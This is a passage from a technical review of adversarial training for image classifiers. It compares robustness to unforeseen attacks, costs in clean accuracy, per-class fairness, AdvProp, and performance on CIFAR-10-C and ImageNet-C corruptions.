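| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400/255 ≈ 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That seems too harsh, since ℓ∞ training tripled the score and ℓ2 training raised it even more. But with a score of 42, the network has less than half the accuracy that training on the attack itself would give.

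As the training perturbation size increased beyond 8/255, the ℓ∞ score kept rising at first while the unforeseen score fell. Someone choosing among these networks by ℓ∞ tests alone would pick the one trained at 16/255, which is worse against the other attacks than the one trained at 4/255. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the decline in the unforeseen score, since between 8/255 and 32/255 clean accuracy fell by about a ninth and the unforeseen score by a quarter.

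The protection also varies widely between attacks, which the average does not show. ℓ2 training helped substantially against all of them except fog. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) gives accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network under three of these attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 0% to 46% under an ℓ∞ version of the JPEG attack, but only from 0% to 11.5% under snow and from 12.5% to 19% under Gabor noise. The JPEG attack may be easier to resist because, like the attack used in training, it makes many small changes all over the picture.

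Some ordinary training methods also help a little. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training picture, raised a ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. That is much less than adversarial training achieved, but AugMix also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. A later version of the study by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, also listed as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, introduces eighteen new attacks and reports more encouraging results, with a range of techniques improving robustness to attacks not seen in training.

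### Visible patches

A patch attack replaces a small region of the picture with anything the attacker likes. The attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object instead of editing the image file. Kang and colleagues mention earlier attacks with patches on stop signs and with modified eyeglass frames, but left them out of their benchmark because each works only on particular kinds of picture.

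Even a small patch can exceed all the usual budgets. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture and contains 75 values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach √75 ≈ 8.7, about 17 times the ℓ2 budget. Norm-based training therefore gives no guarantee against patches, and it might even make them more effective. The concentrated classifier above resists ℓ∞ changes because it relies on one value, but a patch over that value can move the score about 32 times as far as an ℓ∞ attack can. Only measurement can show whether real networks behave this way, but the weak results for fog and snow, which also hide parts of the picture, are not encouraging.

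### Training on several attacks

Training on more attacks protects against those attacks, but it does not necessarily help with others. Kang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, which took twice the computation of ℓ2 training alone. The best score against unforeseen attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding the elastic attack to ℓ∞ training gave scores of at most 65 against the elastic attack, while training on that attack alone reached 91.

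Running every attack at every step also takes more computation as the list grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, run only one of 21 attacks per step. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing. Their method is more likely to choose an attack if the loss under it has been falling quickly, or if losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. It also favours less-used attacks by adding a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the attack was chosen. After 210 choices, an attack used five times gets a bonus of 1.46 and one used 20 times gets 0.73.

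They took an 18-layer network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over three norms (ℓ∞ at 8/255, ℓ2 at 0.5 and ℓ1 at 12) and over the 18 other attacks. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Norms | Other attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% | none |
| One attack per step, chosen at random | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% | 2,387 s |
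| One attack per step, chosen by the bandit method | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 2,408 s |
| All 21 attacks at every step (PCGrad) | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 47,824 s |

Most of the gain comes from training on all the attacks, not from the bandit method. On CIFAR-10, the bandit method's overall average is only 0.4 points higher than that of random choice, about as much as the results vary from run to run. Its lead on SVHN is 1.9 points, which is more convincing. The bandit method also saves time, but random choice saves just as much.

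These figures don't measure robustness to unforeseen attacks, because Wang and colleagues tested the networks on the same 21 attacks they had trained on. The average over the three norms also doesn't show how much of their original ℓ∞ protection the networks lost, though a side experiment suggests they lost some. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on one attack at a time, training on a norm-bounded attack improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones.

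A defender can also wait until a new attack appears and then update the network, as in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), but the network is vulnerable to the attack until it is updated.

### Budgets based on visual similarity

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, tries to cover unforeseen attacks by changing the definition of a small change. It runs the original and the altered picture through a neural network and compares the values inside. If φ(x) is the list of those values for picture x, suitably scaled, the distance is

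d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The attacker may then make any change that keeps d below a budget. Moving a picture by one pixel can change many pixel values greatly but may hardly affect d, because the network used to compute d responds to edges and shapes in much the same way wherever they are. A single budget can therefore allow slight warps and colour shifts as well as noise. The search is harder than in ordinary PGD because there is no simple way to shrink a change that exceeds the budget until it fits. The protection also depends on the measure, since d may be large for some changes that a person would barely notice.

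Wang and colleagues compare their bandit method with perceptual training on MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that combines many attacks at several strengths into one score. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, perceptual training scores 58.5 with 71.6% clean accuracy, and the bandit method scores 57.2 with 72.5%. Perceptual training needed nearly five times as much computation, but it trained on only one kind of attack, while the bandit method had 21 to learn from. The similar scores are therefore some evidence that a better measure of similarity can replace a long list of attacks.

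## What does adversarial training cost on ordinary images?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. The fairest way to measure this loss is to train the same network twice on the same pictures, once with adversarial training and once without. Mądry and colleagues published one such comparison for CIFAR-10 in 2017. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) contains two more, and *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) contains one for the full ImageNet.

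| Pictures | ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.8% | 83.5% | 10.3 points |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes), Yang and colleagues | about 1.3/255 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 3.1 points |
| ImageNet, Xie and colleagues | 4/255 | 81.7% | 78.2% | 3.5 points |

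On CIFAR-10, both networks made more than two and a half times as many mistakes after adversarial training. Accuracy falls less on ImageNet, but the perturbation budgets there are also smaller. Kang and colleagues found that on 100 ImageNet classes, the drop grew from half a percentage point at a budget of 1/255 to almost 16 points at 32/255. Training against some other kinds of attack does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% when it was trained against the worst of ten rotations and shifts.

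These pairs are several years old, and a more recent comparison is only rough because the training recipes and test pictures differ. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 classified 71.0% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly, while Xie and colleagues report 78.3% for a ResNet-101 with standard training. The gap of about seven points suggests that adversarial training still reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

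### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable even with unlimited training data. Their artificial task has the same form as Tramèr and Boneh's, with two classes, +1 and −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature has a mean of +η for class +1 and −η for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1.

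With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the class only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03. The classifier that averages them is then right only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which does not change its sign, so the classifier that uses it still scores 95%.

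No classifier can avoid this choice. In ordinary data, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of inputs, and there the weak features are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of that 5%. Under attack, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones in 95% of inputs, and there the reliable feature is right. Because the classifier still follows the weak features on at least four fifths of these inputs, it gets at most a fifth of them right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. With 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier can reach 95% robust accuracy only if its clean accuracy is no higher than 95%.

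*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. The odds are more than three million to one that an unaltered input with a reliable feature of +1 and a weak average of −0.03 belongs to class −1, so "−1" is the best guess for anyone who does not know about the attack. On the other hand, editing a photograph of a cat does not change the animal that was photographed. Whether the classifier made a mistake depends on whether the label describes the original object or the altered input.

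### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues replied that photographs do not resemble this task. For every CIFAR-10 training picture, they found the nearest training picture of a different class, measured in ℓ∞. The smallest such distance was 0.212, or 54/255. An attacker who moved both pictures towards each other by 8/255 would close less than a third of that gap. The smallest distances on MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet were also at least three times the usual budget, after the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

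They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. This classifier returns the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. If an attacker changes a cat picture by 0.031, the changed picture is at most 0.031 from the nearest cat picture and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from the nearest picture of any other class, so the classifier still returns "cat".

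The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues assumed that the classes overlap and that the attacker can move the weak features of one class onto those of the other. Yang and colleagues assumed that the gap between classes is wider than the attacker can cross. Their measurements support that assumption for the pictures in these datasets, but the test is easy to pass. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, so photographs with random labels would probably look well separated too, apart from near-duplicates.

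The classifier in the proof also depends on having every picture that could belong to each class. A real network is trained on only a sample, and a new picture of a cat may not be close to any cat picture in it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust and accurate classifier can exist without a network being able to learn it from data. Tsipras and colleagues similarly cautioned in 2018 that, even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe part of their accuracy to features that an attacker can manipulate, and would lose that part in robust training.

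### Too few pictures

Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can be both accurate and robust on its training pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of the 50,000 training pictures when they were unaltered, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test pictures, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore large enough to achieve both on the training pictures, but much of what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

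Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them, has recovered some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard training with dropout reached a clean accuracy of 96.7%. The improvement in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was smaller.

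Raghunathan and colleagues use a small linear problem, shown here with numbers filled in, to explain why training on altered pictures with correct labels can cause mistakes on unaltered ones. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), for which y = 1. Many rules fit this input, and the training method picks the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length. Those weights are (0, 0, 1).

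Now add an altered input, (1, 1, 0), for which y is also 1. The shortest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1), because the new input only requires the weights on x₁ and x₂ to add up to 1, and an equal split gives the shortest weights. The rule now wrongly depends on x₂. If x₂ varies much more than x₁, say with variances of 10 and 1, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A third input that separates x₁ from x₂, such as (1, 0, 0), would reduce the error to zero.

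On this account, the loss comes from too little data, so more data should reduce it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already reported that the loss shrinks as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues observed the same on CIFAR-10, then tested robust self-training, in which a network with standard training labels 500,000 extra photographs and a second network trains adversarially on those and the original pictures. The second network reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training without the extra photographs. The figures for training without them match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so other differences in training may account for some of the gain. The extra photographs also raised the clean accuracy of standard training, to 96.4%, so the loss shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

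Tsipras and colleagues had seen almost the reverse. With very few training pictures, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but it reduced clean accuracy as they added more. Both can be true. In a theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the gap in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing when the perturbation budget is small. When the budget is large enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with infinite data.

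Results with larger training sets have since supported the limited-data account. Between the leaderboard records of 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30. The two could hardly have improved together by so much if they were always in conflict. The 2024 network's clean accuracy of 93.7% is only about one point below that of the leaderboard's ordinary network, but this comparison understates the loss from adversarial training because the ordinary network had neither the extra size nor the synthetic pictures. Compared with the 96.4% that standard training reached with 500,000 extra photographs, the loss is nearly three points. More data has removed much of the loss on CIFAR-10, but it is not yet known whether it can remove the rest.

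### Some classes lose much more than others

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD training at 8/255 and compared the results by class. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes for the ordinary network.

| Class | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under PGD |
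|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cats by 23.5 points and raised robustness by 17.3 points. For cars, clean accuracy fell by only 4.3 points and robustness rose by 65.7. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found similar differences between classes with a WideResNet, on SVHN, under ℓ2 attacks and with randomized smoothing.

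One proposed explanation uses two classes with different spreads, where each input is a single number. The easy class follows a bell curve centred on −3 with standard deviation 1, and the hard class follows one centred on +3 with standard deviation 2. The boundary that gives the fewest mistakes overall is at −0.78, with error rates of 1.3% for the easy class and 3.0% for the hard one. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 1 effectively moves the centres to −2 and +2, and the best boundary is then at −0.34. On unaltered inputs, this new boundary lowers the easy class's error rate to 0.4% and raises the hard class's to 4.7%.

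This can be only part of the explanation, because the easy class becomes more accurate in the example, but cars and ships lost accuracy too in the real network.

To even out performance across classes, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the network while checking each class on a separate set of images. If a class did much worse than average, they gave its errors more weight in the loss ("reweighting"), trained it with a larger perturbation budget of up to 16/255 ("remargining"), or did both.

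| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| With reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| With remargining | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| With both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Using both methods together raised robust accuracy on the worst class by 13 points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. That is worthwhile for anyone who cares about the worst class, but an attacker would still succeed on about 70% of its pictures, and AutoAttack would probably succeed on more. Reweighting alone improves robustness only to a limited extent because giving more weight to a class's errors under attack makes the network less accurate on unaltered pictures of that class.

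Later attempts include *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), which tries to balance the classes that attacks start from and the wrong classes they lead to. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several of these methods and found their results unsatisfying.

### Adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

Xie and colleagues used adversarial images to make networks more accurate on ordinary ones. Their method, AdvProp, changes batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. It turns each value v into

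γ · (v − μ)/σ + b,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outputs of one filter over the current batch of pictures. The scale γ and the offset b are learned in training. Xie and colleagues suspected that ordinary and adversarial images have different means and standard deviations, so that mixing them in one batch gives values that suit neither.

AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of these four numbers. Each training step runs the ordinary pictures through the network with the main set, runs their adversarial versions through with the second set, and adds the two losses. Both passes share all the other weights. After training, the engineer discards the second set.

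On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It raised ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 77.1%, while training on the same mixture of clean and adversarial images with a single set of batch-normalization layers lowered it to 73.5%. The second set matters less in large EfficientNets, since B7 reached 85.1% without it. The attack also has to be weak, with budgets between 1/255 and 4/255. For the smallest EfficientNet, a budget of 1/255 raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.6%, but 4/255 lowered it to 77.1%.

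AdvProp does not protect against a strong attack, and Xie and colleagues did not design it as a defence. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in much the same way, with a budget of 8/255, and tested it with each set of batch-normalisation numbers. They also tried separating only some of these numbers.

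| Kept separate in training | Set used in the test | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | ordinary | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| All four numbers | adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| Only γ and b | ordinary | 94.74% | 0.04% |
| Only γ and b | adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% |
| Only μ and σ | ordinary | 89.22% | 42.95% |
| Only μ and σ | adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% |
| None | shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |

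The first row shows AdvProp as engineers use it, with practically no robustness. The same filters with the other set of normalization values give an ordinary adversarially trained network, with the usual loss of clean accuracy. Separating only γ and b has nearly the same effect as separating everything, which casts doubt on the original explanation. The different means and standard deviations are not the main reason the method works. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and that each needs some weights of its own.

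The network with separate μ and σ reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% at a budget of 16/255. The network in the last row scored 49.75% under ten-step PGD, which shows why a strong test is needed.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found the same split on ImageNet with a 152-layer network. With the ordinary set, the network's clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly better than the 78.9% from standard training. With the adversarial set, it scored 38.3% under a 2,000-step attack that aimed for random wrong classes, close to the 39.2% of a network trained only on adversarial images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) points out that a user would have to know which images an attacker had altered before classifying them to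 get both benefits at once.

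## Does it help with noise, blur and weather?

Adversarial training makes a network much better at recognising noisy pictures and worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast ones. Whether it helps on average depends on the perturbation budget, and the budgets researchers use against attackers are too large to help. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 15 kinds of corruption was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, even the best budget raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

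### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

The two standard benchmarks come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who applied the same 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the ImageNet validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in poor light), shot noise (caused by the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
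- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles changes it was not trained on.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

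CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(network) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on ordinary pictures. If AlexNet mislabels 80% of foggy pictures and ResNet-50 mislabels 60%, ResNet-50's corruption error is 75. Without fog, their error rates are 43.5% and 23.9%, so the fog adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's errors and 36.1 to ResNet-50's. The relative mCE divides ResNet-50's increase by AlexNet's, which gives 99 here. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet by this measure. The relative mCE can mislead too, because a program that gives every picture the same label gets a perfect score of zero, as Kireev and colleagues point out.

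CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet, so researchers usually report plain average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and the compression can change results a great deal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took a network trained on noisy pictures and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Two ImageNet-C results are comparable only if both tests used the same version of the pictures.

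### How errors in noise imply adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argued that a network's errors in random noise and its adversarial examples belong to the same region of wrong answers. Take a picture, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the boundary of the region is flat, its distance from the original picture is

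d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the two-class formula from randomized smoothing, with μ = 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, about 24 times that distance. An attacker therefore needs less than half of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to fool the network, even though it labels 99% of such noisy copies correctly. To keep the boundary 0.5 away, the network could make at most about three errors in ten million noisy copies.

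Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, and the nearest adversarial example that PGD could find. For most pictures, the distance to that example was close to the formula's prediction. In one case, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were further away than its errors in noise would suggest.

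They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to an error region of any shape. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts the errors as far away as this bound allows. A network can therefore resist attacks on noisy pictures only if it hardly ever mislabels noisy pictures. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the original, and it does not cover fog or blur.

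The formula also explains how training against tiny changes can help against much larger random ones. In the example, moving the boundary back by 0.1, from 0.23 to 0.33, would cut the error rate in noise from 1% to about 0.04%, even though the length of the noise is 55 times that distance.

The link can fail when the boundary is far from flat. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, while a network with standard training scored 96.9%. Under noise that corrupts single pixels at random, the adversarially trained network scored 27.5% and the standard one 81.4%. The adversarially trained network had learned to apply a brightness threshold, like the MNIST network of Tramèr and Boneh.

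Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on noisy images as a quick check. They tested several published ImageNet defences that only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so all of them would have failed. The MNIST network would also have failed, even though it does resist the ℓ∞ attack it was trained against. Failing the check is therefore a reason to suspect a defence, but it does not prove the defence useless.

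### Gains on noise, losses in fog

Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 8/255 with one given standard training and one trained on Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.1. The table shows results for some of the corruptions, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
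| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
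| Average of 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the average accuracy by 4.6 points, but accuracy fell on seven of the 15 corruptions. The average leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes two extra corruptions, so it is not quite the usual CIFAR-10-C score.

The adversarially trained network fell further behind the ordinary one as the fog and contrast changes became more severe. At the mildest level, it was about eight points behind on both, much the same as on unaltered pictures. At the most severe level, it scored 55.3% on contrast, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and 44.2% on fog, compared with 76.6%.

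Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any picture is a sum of waves, from low frequencies (slow changes in brightness) to high frequencies (fine detail). According to the summary in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), Yin and colleagues hypothesised that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both help against high-frequency changes.

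Random noise is mostly fine detail. It spreads its energy evenly over all the waves that make up a picture, and only 81 of the 1,024 waves in a 32 × 32 picture have four cycles or fewer in each direction, so these slow waves get just 8% of the noise. Fog, by contrast, varies smoothly across the picture. Lowering the contrast shrinks every difference in brightness, and most of the variation in brightness in photographs is slow. A network that has learned to rely less on fine detail must rely more on the broad patterns that fog and low contrast weaken.

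Blur removes fine detail, so it should do less harm to an adversarially trained network if that network relies less on such detail. The raw accuracies for defocus and motion blur do not show this advantage, but adversarial training had already lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight points. Defocus blur lowered it by a further four points, compared with nearly ten for the ordinary network. The frequency explanation therefore fits the blur results better when each network is compared with its own accuracy on unaltered pictures.

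Adversarial training may also hurt accuracy on fog and low contrast because a robust network cannot depend on faint edges. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase any edge up to 16 brightness steps high by brightening the dark side and darkening the bright side, and low contrast can reduce an edge of 80 steps to 16. This can't be the whole reason, because Kireev and colleagues saw losses on fog and contrast even at the smallest budget they tried.

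Early results on ImageNet were discouraging. According to Kireev and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-C to test adversarially trained networks from three earlier papers and found no improvement over standard training. The common view became that adversarial training does not help with corruptions and may do harm.

### Smaller budgets

Kireev and colleagues objected that these tests had used ready-made networks, with budgets chosen for resisting attacks. They trained 18-layer networks at a range of budgets and kept the one that did best on corrupted pictures. For ImageNet they used only 100 of the classes, because searching over budgets on the full dataset would have taken too much computation. One-step training worked at small budgets without catastrophic overfitting, which reduced the computation each run needed.

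| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with a consistency term | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
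| AugMix, consistency term and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

The best ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. Training at 0.1 helped against changes many times larger. Of the 75 altered versions of CIFAR-10, only the mildest defocus blur changes pictures by an average ℓ2 length of less than 0.5, and the most severe fog reaches 10.2. The length of a change is also a poor predictor of the errors it causes. Severe brightening changes pictures more than severe fog does but causes far fewer errors.

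A larger budget gives more protection against noise, but it lowers clean accuracy, which also reduces accuracy on every other corruption. The best compromise depends on the corruption, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 working best for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

These results explain much of the earlier disagreement on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the gain on noise and the loss of clean accuracy roughly cancel, so small differences can decide the outcome. The network Ford and colleagues tested did 4.6 points better than one with standard training, and the one Kireev and colleagues trained did slightly worse. The two studies used different networks, training settings and sets of corruptions.

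The ImageNet results are much less encouraging. ℓ∞ training gained 0.2 points, which is too small to count. ℓ2 training gained 0.9 points, which is still small given that the researchers tuned its budget on the test corruptions, though they report that choosing budgets on separate corruptions led to the same results. On ImageNet, a smaller budget avoids the harm but brings little benefit, so Rusak and colleagues' negative finding largely stands.

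### Random noise as an alternative

Adding random noise to the training pictures is simpler than generating attacks and takes less computation. But Kireev and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every picture worked less well than adversarial training on both datasets. The added noise improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on the weather and digital corruptions. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all four corruption categories.

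They traced the difference to what they call σ-overfitting. Noise with σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 picture nearly always has a length close to 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.77, because the random sizes of the 3,072 changes average out. Training on such pictures therefore teaches the network only about changes of that length. The network's loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise level used in training and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training does not have this problem, since its objective covers every change up to the budget.

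An easy remedy is to leave half of the pictures in each batch without noise. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above both kinds of adversarial training. On ImageNet-100-C, accuracy reached 55.2%, nearly seven points above ℓ2 training, though clean accuracy fell by almost three points.

Kireev and colleagues do not consider the advantage of training on Gaussian noise fair, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and training on it also helps with the other kinds of noise. They conclude that adversarial training does nearly as well as training on noise, without knowing the corruptions in advance. This conclusion is reasonable for the CIFAR-10 results but not for the ImageNet results.

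AugMix, with an extra loss term that rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of an image, did better still. It scored five points higher than ℓ2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C and eleven points higher on ImageNet-100-C, with no loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet-100. This makes it a good first choice for anyone who cares only about corruptions.

Adversarial training can still improve accuracy on corrupted images. RLAT, a variant by Kireev and colleagues, also adds worst-case changes to the values inside the network, to approximate perceptual adversarial training with less computation. On its own, it reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C. Adding it to AugMix with the consistency term raised accuracy by one to two percentage points on each.

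### Calibration

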